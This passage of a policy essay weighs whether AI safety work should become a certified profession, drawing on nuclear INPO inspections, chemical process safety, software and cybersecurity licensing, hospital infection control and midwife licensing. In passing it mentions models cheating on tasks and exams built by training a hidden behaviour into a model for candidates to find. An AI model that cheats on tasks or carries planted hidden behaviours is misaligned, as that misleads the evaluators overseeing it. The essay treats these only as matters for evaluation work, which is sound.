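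Chemical engineering, whose members designed the plants, absorbed process safety because general knowledge of workplace safety was not enough. By the same reasoning, the people who train AI models should take on AI safety. People who want existing professions to absorb AI safety can therefore cite this history, but it does not favour safety engineers. It supports Sharma and Russell at least as well as it supports Dobbe or Kroll.

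Machine learning also has no institution with the reach that AIChE had. AIChE could ask ABET to change the standard training for chemical engineers, but AI companies hire model developers with degrees in many subjects. Chemical engineers already understood the reactions that could kill people and needed to apply that knowledge more consistently, whereas AI developers still can't explain much of what their models do.

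### Why nuclear companies obey their own inspectors

The chemical industry also launched Responsible Care, a voluntary safety programme that began in Canada in 1985. The American Chemistry Council can expel companies that ignore it, but executives have more often relied on peer pressure at industry meetings, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. American nuclear companies had already built a much stronger system of peer pressure.

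On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. The accident began with mechanical faults, and human errors made it much worse. *Nuclear Worker Training* (Lochbaum, 2016) recounts that inquiries found operators throughout the industry lacked the training to respond to accidents. A presidential commission called for strict government standards but also told the industry to set and enforce its own. Two months later, in December 1979, the companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

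INPO belonged to the companies, and most of its directors were their chief executives, so it was not a professional association. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, continued to license and inspect plants.

Around 2010, INPO inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years. In a team of about 20, a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were staff of other companies who had joined for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site and up to two more on the report. They watched how people worked, including how operators handled emergencies in a simulator, and INPO discouraged them from treating the inspection as a checklist. The visiting staff took ideas back to their own plants. Jim Ellis, INPO's chief executive, told the oil spill commission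 that about 13,000 people from the industry had taken part by 2010 (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear the example for safety culture*).

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews to investigate why powerful companies would submit to this. Before the accident, each company had run its plants like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, executives saw that another accident at any plant could ruin them all, so even well-run companies had a direct interest in how the worst-run one behaved.

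According to the oil spill commission, INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room once a year and reads out every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40% of sites get a 1, and 10 to 15% get a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant gets a 4 must explain why on the spot. A 5 leads to a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At dinner, in front of the whole conference, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1.

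The grades also affect what companies pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an industry mutual, insures their plants. It may view the grades, and it charges highly rated sites less. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from another source. No company has ever tried this, and one that did might lose its insurance.

The regulator's powers also matter, as events at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania showed. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and stronger letters, but the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems to INPO's satisfaction. The regulator, the NRC, then ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO condemned the company's recovery plan, and in 1988 several top executives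 lost their jobs. Other companies concluded that INPO had real power, but the executives might have held out longer if the regulator had not been able to close the plant.

INPO also had to hire inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected, so it matched industry salaries, which a government agency usually cannot do. Its budget in 2010 was $99 million.

### Accredited training instead of a new profession

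The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) accredited the training programmes that companies ran for operators, maintenance workers and technical staff. It did not create a new credential for nuclear safety specialists. Reactor operators already needed a federal licence, with written and oral examinations, before Three Mile Island.

The nuclear industry preferred INPO's accreditation of training to government rules. A 1982 law had required the NRC to address the training of nuclear workers, and in February 1984 the agency's staff proposed regulations. The companies objected, and the commissioners sided with them three to two. In December 1984 the industry promised to have ten training programmes at each older plant ready for accreditation by the end of 1985. A month later Senator Patrick Moynihan introduced a bill for a national academy that would train the workers instead. In March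 1985 the NRC published a policy statement endorsing INPO's accreditation.

Public Citizen, a campaign group, argued that the law required actual rules, and in 1990 a federal court agreed. The NRC issued them in April 1993, 14 years after the accident. They required companies to base training on a systematic analysis of each job, for nine categories of workers without licences. INPO kept its central role. In 1999 the NRC still monitored accreditation instead of routinely inspecting training, according to its *Annual Report on the Effectiveness of Training in the Nuclear Industry* (2000). The NRC sent staff to nine meetings of the accrediting board and inspected two plants whose trainee operators had done badly in licensing examinations.

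A similar arrangement could work for AI. Companies could keep running their own courses and fellowships while an outside body checked whether these taught people to do their jobs. This would not require a single syllabus for everyone in AI safety first. But the checks would be only as good as the analysis of what each job involves, and the tasks of an evaluator or alignment researcher change much faster than those of a reactor operator.

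### An INPO for AI

After the 2010 spill, the oil spill commission considered whether oil companies could copy INPO. It saw promising similarities with the nuclear industry. Oil companies had plenty of money, an accident by one could hurt them all, and none could drill offshore without government permission. But nuclear companies ran a small number of fixed sites with a few known designs, while oil companies used many technologies and worried about revealing secrets to competitors. Oil companies also feared that cooperating on safety might get them accused of breaking competition law.

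By these tests, frontier AI companies are in some ways better placed than oil companies. There are few of them, they can afford expensive inspectors, and a disaster caused by one model would probably bring restrictions on the rest. But trade secrets are a bigger obstacle for them than for American electricity companies in 1979, which mostly served their own territories and so lost little by showing each other how they ran a control room. An inspector on loan from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things that could help OpenAI compete.

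AI companies also lack the outside pressure that made INPO effective. They don't need a federal licence to train a model, and they have no industry insurer that could withdraw cover. The commission warned about self-policing without such pressure. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to foresee the effects of a fall in the housing market. The White House accord with AI companies is also voluntary.

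An INPO for AI would also involve a good deal of secrecy. INPO shows a plant's assessment only to the company's chief executive and site managers, though it alerts the NRC to serious problems. This confidentiality probably makes staff more candid with inspectors, but it prevents the public from checking the results. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and asked whether it can be impartial when the industry funds it. AI evaluators who signed the September letter wanted full editorial control of their findings, which INPO's inspectors do not have.

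### How long it took

The table shows how many years it took to establish an association and a credential, counting from either the first recognised danger or the event that forced a change. These starting points are decades apart for radiation and chemicals, so the table includes both.

| Field | Starting point | Years to an association | Years to a credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation protection | First committee on X-ray hazards, 1899 | 56 (Health Physics Society, 1955) | 61 (first examination, 1960) |
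| Radiation protection | First full-time group, 1942 | 13 | 18 |
| Missile safety | First Air Force specification, 1962 | 1 (Aerospace System Safety Society, 1963) | None in the Society's history |
| Chemical process safety | First ammonia plant symposium, 1955 | 30 (CCPS, 1985) | 61 (CCPS certificate, 2016) |
| Chemical process safety | Bhopal, 1984 | Less than 1 | 31 |
| Nuclear power stations | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Less than 1 (INPO, 1979) | 6, to the NRC's endorsement of accredited training (1985) |

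The missile figure is a minimum because the accidents began before the specification. The nuclear figure also starts late, because the Atomic Energy Commission defended the safety of nuclear power in public debate for years before Three Mile Island.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety was founded within a year of Bhopal, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations within a year of Three Mile Island. Both could start quickly because their members were companies, and a small number of executives could agree to pay for them. How soon credentials for individuals appeared depended on how much people wanted them. Health physicists held their first certification examination five years after founding their society, because they had no other recognised qualification and other scientists looked down on them.

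Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, spoke to experts in fields including aerospace, cybersecurity and medical devices for *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023). It found that certification was consistently among the last parts of a field's governance to mature, because the standard has to exist first. But it advised discussing certification early, so that certification and standards could develop together.

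### What decided between a new profession and absorption

These four American cases suggest why some hazards produced new specialists and others did not. They can't prove a general rule, though, and other fields, such as cybersecurity or hospital infection control, might complicate it.

The clearest difference between these technologies is whether one profession already controlled the design. Chemical engineers designed chemical processes, so they could prevent accidents by changing their own practice, and they had the institutions to teach the change. No single profession had that control over radiation, since physicists built the reactors, doctors used the X-ray machines and chemists handled radioactive materials. A missile combined the work of many kinds of engineers, none of whom was responsible for the whole.

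Machine learning researchers fall between these cases. They choose a model's data and training methods, so they control its design as far as anyone does. But they have no equivalent of AIChE. In Abbott's terms, they have established jurisdiction in the workplace but have barely begun to claim it from legislators or the public.

Whether a hazard appears in many industries also affects whether a separate profession forms around it. Weapons laboratories, hospitals, universities and factories all used radiation, so a specialist in it could be useful in any of them, and a certificate that didn't depend on one employer was worth having. System safety moved from missiles to the Apollo programme and then to other fields. Process safety also spans industries, since oil, drug and mining companies take part in CCPS, but it did not become a separate profession. Chemical engineers could work on the processes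 in many of these plants. A hazard that crosses industries therefore seems to favour a new profession mainly where no existing one works across them.

AI looks more like radiation in this respect. A hospital, a bank and a carmaker may all build products on the same frontier model, which none of their engineers designed. Car engineers can assess what happens when the model gives a driver bad directions, but they need someone else to explain how the model behaves and how far to trust its test results. Specialists in frontier models could provide that knowledge in each industry, as health physicists did for radiation, while the industry's own engineers remained responsible for the finished product.

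Finally, specialists need an organisation that insists on their work. The AEC trained and employed health physicists, and state governments later asked for their certificate. The Air Force made contractors do system safety work. In the nuclear industry, the NRC and the insurer gave companies good reasons to listen to INPO. Chemical companies faced less pressure to hire people with a process safety qualification, and 27 years passed between Bhopal and the change to the chemical engineering degree.

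Governments have so far created more demand for AI auditing organisations than for qualified individuals, which gives evaluators a better start than anyone else in AI safety. Neither of California's audit laws requires an AI company's head of safety to hold a qualification, whereas some states required the people who ran their radiation programmes to hold one.

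## Whether the field knows enough to certify people

When health physicists set their first certification examination in 1960, they could test established knowledge, such as how to measure a dose of radiation. An examiner in AI safety would have to decide which answers are right while researchers still disagree about the field's methods. American software engineers faced the same difficulty when Texas began to license them in 1998.

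### The licence that few software engineers wanted

The Texas Board of Professional Engineers made software engineering a licensed discipline in June of that year. According to *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, it hoped to improve the education of programmers and the software they wrote. Texas excused some experienced applicants from the usual examinations. By May 2002, the board's website listed 44 licensed software engineers.

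The board also asked two computing societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help decide what a licensing exam should test. The societies had worked together since 1993 on a code of ethics, a curriculum and a description of what software engineers should know. But in May 1999 ACM's council declared licensing premature, and a year later ACM left the societies' joint committee, which it thought had become too focused on licensing. ACM (2002) explained that people would see a licence as an authoritative statement that the holder could produce reliable software. It concluded that "our state of knowledge and practice is too immature to give such assurances".

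Nancy Leveson, whose ideas underlie much of the case for treating AI safety as safety engineering, co-led ACM's inquiry into licensing for safety-critical software. Knight and Leveson (2002), in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, reported that the inquiry had found no comprehensive, agreed body of knowledge for such software. An IEEE committee was writing down what software engineers should know, but it had deliberately left out the special knowledge that safety-critical systems require. Examiners had also switched to setting only multiple-choice questions, because candidates who lost marks on questions that needed a grader's judgement had gone to court. Knight and Leveson doubted that multiple-choice questions could test skill in safety-critical software.

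Supporters of licensing pressed on, and ten state boards backed a national exam. Laplante predicted in *Safe and secure software systems* that at least ten states would require licences for some software engineers by 2013 and that nearly all the others would within a few years. NCEES, the council of state boards that ran the exam, first offered it in 2013 and reported in 2018 that 81 people had taken it in five sittings. Another 19 registered for April 2018. NCEES withdrew the exam after the April 2019 sitting.

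Immature knowledge explains why ACM refused to help, but not why so few people took the exam. By 2013 the exam's developers had agreed on enough material to write it. Licences are also uncommon in electrical engineering, an older field with settled knowledge. Knight and Leveson found that about 40% of American civil engineers were licensed in 2001, compared with 10% of electrical engineers. Civil engineers often submit designs to state agencies, which require a licensed engineer to authorise them. Most states exempt engineers who work for companies, and companies employed nearly everyone who wrote safety-critical software.

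This exemption largely explains the lack of demand, since programmers who didn't need a licence had little reason to study for one. The preliminary exam reduced demand further by covering subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. IEEE-USA pointed out that many competent software engineers had not studied for that exam, and that those who had could take the computer engineering exam instead. Hadley (2022), in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, adds that enforcement was weak and concludes that licensing AI developers looks unpromising too. The history supports a narrower conclusion, that people won't take an exam if they can do the same work without it. It doesn't show how well the exam identified competent engineers.

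### Criteria from cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has more in common with AI safety, because its specialists face opponents who adapt and tools that change quickly. The US government's scientific advisers considered whether to professionalise this workforce in the National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013). They set two conditions that an occupation should meet first:

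1. It has well-defined characteristics, including stable knowledge and skills, stable roles and boundaries, career ladders and agreed ethical standards.
2. There is credible evidence of a deficiency, such as missing skills, doubts about practitioners' legitimacy or concern about accountability.

If an occupation meets both, the council would still weigh three risks. A credential may keep out people whom employers need. It may give employers false certainty about who is best for a job. The standard behind it may be out of date by the time it is published, or may discourage people from learning anything it leaves out.

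The council concluded that cybersecurity as a whole was too young and varied to be one profession, though particular occupations within it might be ready sooner. It suggested encouraging credentials before requiring them. The shortage of staff was a reason not to create barriers to entry, and Nextgov's *Cybersecurity Field Not Ready to Be Professionalized, Study Finds* (2013) led with this point.

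Britain later took a similar route. The UK Cyber Security Council, which the government helped set up and which now has a royal charter, publishes a common standard of competence and commitment. It assesses people against that standard in separate specialisms and awards titles up to chartered status. The titles are voluntary, so employers can use them to choose between applicants without having to reject everyone who lacks one.

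### AI safety against the same criteria

The first part of the first condition is stable knowledge and skills. For *Going pro?*, a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, model evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance requires technical skill, a grasp of law and policy, and experience of managing risk, and that it would take a team to supply all three. But they described the work itself so differently that Groves and colleagues could not identify a coherent set of activities to call AI assurance.

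Frontier models are the hardest area in which to certify people. Auditors have fairly well-established ways to look for bias in older predictive systems, such as those that score job applicants. But one practitioner thought the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. An exam needs material that changes more slowly. NCEES generally revises the contents of its civil engineering exams every five to seven years, according to ENR's *Civil engineer license exam update focuses on specializations*, while the main subjects of AI safety research changed in the five years to 2025.

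Evaluators can reach useful conclusions about AI models, but they have no general method that an examiner could ask every candidate to apply. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very hard to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said researchers had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that systems of several agents add further sources of variation. But Mallen also thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models, when they cheat on a task, aren't pursuing a goal beyond that task.

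Roles and boundaries are no more stable. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed, especially those from finance, wanted to reserve "audit" for a formal process with defined standards and consequences, while others used it as a convenient label for whatever services they sold. Participants at a September 2025 workshop of more than 50 specialists discussed a lack of standardisation among people who do responsible AI work (techUK, 2025).

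The field barely has career ladders. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes research with the Alan Turing Institute that found no clear and accessible route into AI auditing. Firms trained their own auditors because relevant courses were expensive and few had practical value. Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard on testing conditions and conflicts of interest, but no code of ethics binds everyone who does the work.

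AI safety comes closer to meeting the second condition, evidence of a deficiency. British assurance firms told the government that they struggled to find people with the full range of skills, and the government could not tell how good the services on sale were. The government also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. But these problems are mostly with tools and firms. Certifying evaluators also would not fix evaluations that fail because nobody has invented a better method or because the company withheld information.

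AI safety as a whole therefore fails the first of the two conditions that the council's recommendation requires. Some specialisms, such as auditing hiring software for bias, are closer to meeting it, but even there lawmakers may have fixed the standard too early. New York City's law on hiring tools requires auditors to calculate an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool picks 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. A tool that chose applicants at random would score close to 1, the ideal result, even though it would be useless for finding good employees. Several of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed criticised the law for this reason, while others welcomed it as a start. An auditor trained only to pass an exam on the law could miss this problem.

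Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI, so keeping people out would do a lot of harm. California's register of auditors avoids this problem by not requiring an examination. The risk of false certainty depends on whether experts agree about what good judgement looks like, and one recent experiment roughly measured how much they do.

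### How often safety researchers agree

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research by comparing the models' judgements with human ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience judged them. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. They then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher preferred the same proposal as the people in the other pair, who had not heard that researcher's discussion.

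Before the discussions, researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Afterwards they agreed 49% of the time, so discussion alone did not help. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion, and these made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimated agreement at 77%. A more common method gives an estimate of 83% but covers only 50 of those pairs.

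Suppose an examiner for a certificate turns 20 such pairs into questions, counts one researcher's preference as the right answer to each, and sets the pass mark at 14. If the questions are independent, these figures imply that another researcher's chance of passing depends on which pairs the examiner uses.

| Pairs used as questions | Agreement between researchers | Chance that an experienced researcher passes | Chance that a guesser passes |
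|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, before discussion | 53% | 10% | 6% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 53% | 6% |
| The 92 selected pairs | 77% | 84% | 6% |

Nine in ten experts would fail an exam made from all the pairs, and it would be almost useless for telling experts from guessers. An exam made from the selected pairs would work quite well, but it would leave out the questions on which experts disagree or feel unsure. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model's release may need help with those questions.

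Researchers who judge proposals well can still disagree often. If each one independently identifies the better proposal with probability *q*, two of them agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². At *q* = 0.8 this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%, so people who are right four times out of five would disagree about a third of the time. Researchers can also agree because they share a mistake. All ten came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, so some may have learned the same mistakes from the same mentors. Nobody carried out the proposals to find out which were better, and the level of agreement alone can't prove whether the researchers judged well or badly.

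The experiment probably understates what researchers could do with more care. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, and another hour to discuss them, and some proposals were outside their specialism. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that nobody could form a considered opinion under such conditions. Choosing a research project is also a different task from deciding whether a finished model is safe.

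The recorded discussions show why people disagreed, which makes them more informative than the percentages. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. Better training would help with both. Another 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise or how future AI would behave, which only further research can settle. In 21%, researchers gave different weight to a project's importance, novelty and chance of success. People can do this even when they agree on the facts, so an examining board would have to accept different answers to some questions and mark the reasoning.

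### What the certificates on sale examine

Several organisations already sell AI certificates without this agreement, and these mainly cover rules and management. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers one in AI governance, which covers how AI works, the relevant laws and standards, and how an organisation should oversee AI development and use. ISACA, an association of information technology auditors, offers one in AI audit to people who already hold an auditing qualification. It covers governance and risk, the running of AI systems, and audit techniques. Despite its name, the Cloud Security Alliance's "Trusted AI Safety Expert" certificate deals mainly with securing and governing AI systems. IEEE, the engineering society, trains assessors to check AI products against its criteria for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy.

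These subjects are useful to someone checking whether a bank keeps proper records of its AI systems. None of the four certificates requires a candidate to test a frontier model for hidden abilities and defend a conclusion about its safety. Smaller organisations, including BABL AI and ForHumanity, also certify AI auditors. In 2025 the UK government found it difficult to judge the quality of existing AI assurance certificates. It noted that none came from an organisation accredited by the national body that checks certifiers.

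A candidate can also learn a standard thoroughly without learning to recognise good work. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some criteria in ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, by doing either very little or an enormous amount. Buyers can't easily tell which certificates imply real ability. Experienced practitioners have little reason to collect them, and Groves and colleagues warn that a certificate could therefore come to mark its holder as a beginner. When asked who should do the certifying, many of their interviewees proposed their own organisations.

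### Writing the exam before the knowledge is settled

People who favour credentials can reasonably reply that a field may never settle its knowledge if it waits to certify people. To write an exam, people have to agree on what a competent practitioner does, and trying to agree shows them what they don't know. C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reports that the exam began with a study of practitioners' activities and knowledge. The first health physics board studied 100 established practitioners for the same purpose. Sharma argues that a licensed profession would have to improve its immature standards.

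A survey of practitioners records what they do, which may not be what works. If most evaluators rely on a weak test, a syllabus based on their practice will teach that test to later evaluators. A field can also do much of the work of describing its knowledge without examining anybody. The software societies began describing theirs before Texas asked for help with a licence, and ACM promised to continue that work when it refused to help.

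Britain is trying to build the knowledge before the credential. In its roadmap, the government compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes that firms use, and accrediting the firms. It was wary of certifying processes, partly because a certificate might imply a consensus that didn't exist and make it harder for firms to change their methods. It thought certifying or registering individuals had the most potential in the near term, but that setting up a regulated industry body and a professional standard immediately "may be premature".

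The government instead set up an AI Assurance Consortium, chaired by BCS, the chartered institute for information technology. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists the consortium's first-year tasks as a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework for different roles, and a map of the information assurance firms need from clients. Certification would come later, probably starting with AI auditors. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* leaves open whether the profession should use certification or registration.

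This order fits the evidence from software and cybersecurity, provided the consortium doesn't write one syllabus for everyone. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks, so that someone could qualify in hiring tools without claiming to understand frontier models. A frontier track could begin with the parts of the work that have right answers, such as calculating how much a clean test record proves or spotting that two safeguards share a weakness.

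The examiners could also create questions with known answers. They could train a hidden behaviour into a model and give candidates a few days to find it, or ask them to find a serious flaw in an evaluation report. Such an exam would be expensive, and someone who found a planted behaviour might still miss one that had emerged by itself. But a board that set new tasks each year would build up a record of which methods worked and which failed, and evaluators could use that record even if they never took the exam.

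## Whether safety professions reduce harm

An exam can show that an evaluator is competent, but competent evaluators may still prevent little harm. People who want to organise AI safety work, inside safety engineering or outside it, assume that organised safety workers make the public safer. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI. Researchers have tested it in hospitals and childbirth, with fairly encouraging results. The evidence on safety staff in industry is much weaker.

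### Infection control in American hospitals

Patients often catch infections in hospital, for example from a catheter or through a surgical wound. In the 1960s some American hospitals began programmes to prevent this, mostly by retraining their own nurses and laboratory staff. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC) then set up the Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial Infection Control (SENIC) to find out whether they worked. ("Nosocomial" means acquired in hospital.) According to CDC's *Public Health Focus*, the researchers reviewed the records of more than 339,000 patients at 338 randomly chosen hospitals. They compared infection rates in 1970 with rates in 1975–76, after many hospitals had started programmes.

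Haley, Culver and colleagues (1985), in *The efficacy of infection surveillance and control programs in preventing nosocomial infections*, found that the best programmes reduced infections by 32%. These programmes had four features:

- organised monitoring and control of infections;
- an infection control nurse for every 250 beds;
- a physician trained in infection control; and
- a system for reporting infection rates to surgeons.

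In hospitals without effective programmes, infections rose by 18% over the same period. According to CDC, the programmes cost $60,000 per 250 beds in 1985 dollars, or $243 million for the whole country, when hospital infections cost about $4 billion a year. A programme that prevented 6% of infections would therefore pay for itself.

The study's main weakness is that hospitals chose whether to start a programme. Haley and colleagues adjusted for differences between hospitals and patients, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences, such as a new director who cared about hygiene. A programme might also change the records the study relied on. If a nurse who looks for infections gets doctors to write more of them down, a good programme will look worse than it is. *Effect of an infection surveillance and control program on the accuracy* describes a trial at one hospital to check for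 this problem.

SENIC is still unusually strong evidence that trained staff with specific tasks reduce harm, but it provides no evidence about credentials. Dixon recounts in *Control of Health-Care--Associated Infections, 1961--2011* that infection control practitioners formed an association in 1972 and introduced certification in 1980, four years after SENIC's data end. Many of the early practitioners had taken a week-long CDC course or learned from someone who had.

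As the profession grew, it prevented far fewer infections than it could have. From 1976 the main accrediting body required hospitals to have an infection control programme. By 1983 programmes were preventing about 9% of hospital infections nationwide, up from 6% in the mid-1970s, though 32% was possible. *Update from the SENIC project. Hospital infection control* (1985) reports that the share of hospitals giving surgeons their own infection rates had fallen from 19% to 13%. Hospitals had met the requirement while leaving out parts of the programme that made it work. A law that only required AI companies to have a safety team could easily have the same result.

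### Certificates and staffing levels

*Impact of certified infection preventionists in acute care settings* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reviewed eight studies of whether certified infection control staff do better than uncertified ones. Certified staff seemed to know more about which practices work, and hospitals where they were in charge were more likely to adopt some of those practices. Only three of the studies looked at infection rates, and only one of those found a benefit. In that study, hospitals where the infection control director was certified had fewer bloodstream infections with a drug-resistant bacterium. All eight studies compared hospitals at a single point in time, so better hospitals may have hired more certified people. The board that sells the certificate paid for the review, which makes its lukewarm conclusion more believable.

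Studies of staffing levels are somewhat more favourable. *Infection preventionist staffing levels and rates of 10 types of healthcare-associated infections* (Clifford, Newhart and colleagues, 2022) followed a 528-bed hospital for almost nine years, while its infection control team varied from about two to eight people. Eight of the ten types of infection peaked when the team was smallest and least experienced. But bloodstream infections from central lines rose when the hospital was short of ordinary nurses, even though it had infection control specialists at the time.

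CIDRAP's *Understaffed hospitals have higher rates of infection* reports that, among 390 hospitals, those with more infection control staff than a staffing calculator recommended tended to have fewer infections. Most of the well-staffed hospitals were small, and large hospitals often treat sicker patients, which might explain part of the difference, though the president of the practitioners' association called the link "undeniable". However, The Hospitalist describes a hospital-wide programme in Jena, Germany, that produced no significant fall in infections overall.

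American hospitals now employ about three times as many infection control specialists per bed as SENIC recommended, according to a 2018 survey cited by Talbot, Baliga and colleagues (2025) in *SHEA/APIC/IDSA/PIDS multisociety position paper*. Writing for four professional societies, they want hospitals to provide more, but they acknowledge that their advice on physicians' time rests largely on expert opinion. The field still has no better study of how many people it needs than SENIC, which is half a century old.

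### Licensing midwives

The best evidence for licensing comes from childbirth in the early twentieth century. About half of American births around 1900 took place without a doctor, usually with a midwife who had no formal training. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states began to require midwives to hold a licence. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, used the different dates of these laws to estimate their effect on mothers' deaths. In simplified form, their model is

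ln(*M*) = *βL* + state effect + year effect + other factors

where *M* is the number of maternal deaths per 100,000 live births in a given state and year, and *L* is 1 if the state required a licence and 0 if it didn't. The state effect allows for lasting differences between states, and the year effect for national changes such as new drugs. What remains, *β*, is the change in deaths that came with a licensing law.

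The estimated *β* of about −0.076 means that the midwifery laws reduced maternal deaths by about 7.3%. Maternal deaths averaged 648 per 100,000 births over the period, so the laws prevented roughly 45 deaths per 100,000 births. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War. If all the benefit went to their patients, deaths among those women fell by about 18% (7.3/40).

States with midwife licensing laws might also have been improving hygiene in other ways. To test this, Anderson and colleagues checked whether the laws were associated with fewer deaths from tetanus, malaria, influenza, tuberculosis and infections unrelated to childbirth, and found that they were not. Maternal deaths also had not started to fall faster before the laws took effect. Data from 539 towns and cities gave a similar estimate, a 6.7% reduction in maternal deaths, after the researchers allowed for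 local trends, though this estimate was less certain. The estimated reduction was larger in urban areas, where officials enforced the laws more strictly.

Most of these laws set low requirements for a licence. In eight of the 18 states with usable data, a midwife could qualify through basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer, and deaths fell by about 5%. Requiring an exam instead made almost no difference. Deaths fell further in states that required graduation from a midwifery school, but the estimate was too uncertain to attribute the drop to the schooling. Sharma's plan for AI engineers, which includes accredited degrees, would require much more than most of these laws did.

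The midwives learned to keep clean, to interfere as little as possible and to recognise when to call a doctor. Some states also banned them from using forceps or giving drugs. The laws combined training, supervision and these bans, so the study cannot separate their effects. It does suggest that a licence's requirements matter more than the licence itself. Most states licensed doctors by 1900, yet studies from the time found that more mothers died under doctors' care than under trained midwives'. Doctors used forceps too often and carried infections from other patients.

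### What licences cost

Nearly a third of American workers now need a licence, and most economists are less enthusiastic about the results. Anderson and colleagues cite estimates by Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger that licensed workers earn 11% to 18% more than similar unlicensed workers, presumably because licences limit competition. Customers pay for this and do not always get better service. Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared the teeth of US Air Force recruits who had grown up under strict or lenient licensing rules for dentists. They found that strict rules were associated with higher prices but not with better teeth.

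Newer research on health care has mostly found the same. Barring nurse practitioners from prescribing controlled drugs raised the price of children's check-ups without affecting infant deaths. Requiring doctors to supervise nurse midwives led to more caesarean sections but no measurable change in babies' health. In child care, regulation improved the quality of centres but reduced their number, so some children received better care while others may have lost a place.

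Higher prices can even make a licence dangerous. Suppose 10 in 1,000 customers of an unlicensed trade come to harm, and licensing reduces this to 8. It also raises the price, so a share *s* of customers do the job themselves, and 20 in 1,000 of those come to harm. The new rate per 1,000 is

8(1 − *s*) + 20*s* = 8 + 12*s*

If more than a sixth of customers drop out, licensing increases the total harm. The same could happen in AI if small developers could not afford a licensed evaluator and released their products without outside testing. A law could prevent this by making evaluation compulsory, but some developers would then have to give up their products, including useful products.

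Anderson and colleagues think their result differs from the others because midwifery had no regulation at all before these laws, while most modern studies look at small changes to existing rules. AI evaluation is also starting without regulation. But a first licence doesn't always improve health. Between 1989 and 2021, some American states began to license midwives without nursing degrees. Kiser found that home births in these states increased by 20% to 30%, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. These licences gave women more choice, whereas under the early laws midwives had learned to avoid a common cause of death.

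### Safety work and the safety of work

Factories, mines and building sites employ many safety professionals, and AI companies' safety teams probably have more in common with them than with midwives. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish "safety work", which is any activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as writing a risk assessment, from the "safety of work", which is the prevention of injury. They argue that organisations often do safety work for reasons other than preventing injuries, including to show that they take safety seriously, and that it may or may not prevent injuries.

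The critical blog post *smoke screen safety* lists four kinds of safety work. Social safety work affirms that an organisation values safety, demonstrated safety work proves it to outsiders, administrative safety work sets and follows rules, and physical safety work changes the workplace. At an AI company, publishing a risk report would be demonstrated safety work, and cutting off an agent's internet access would be the nearest thing to physical safety work.

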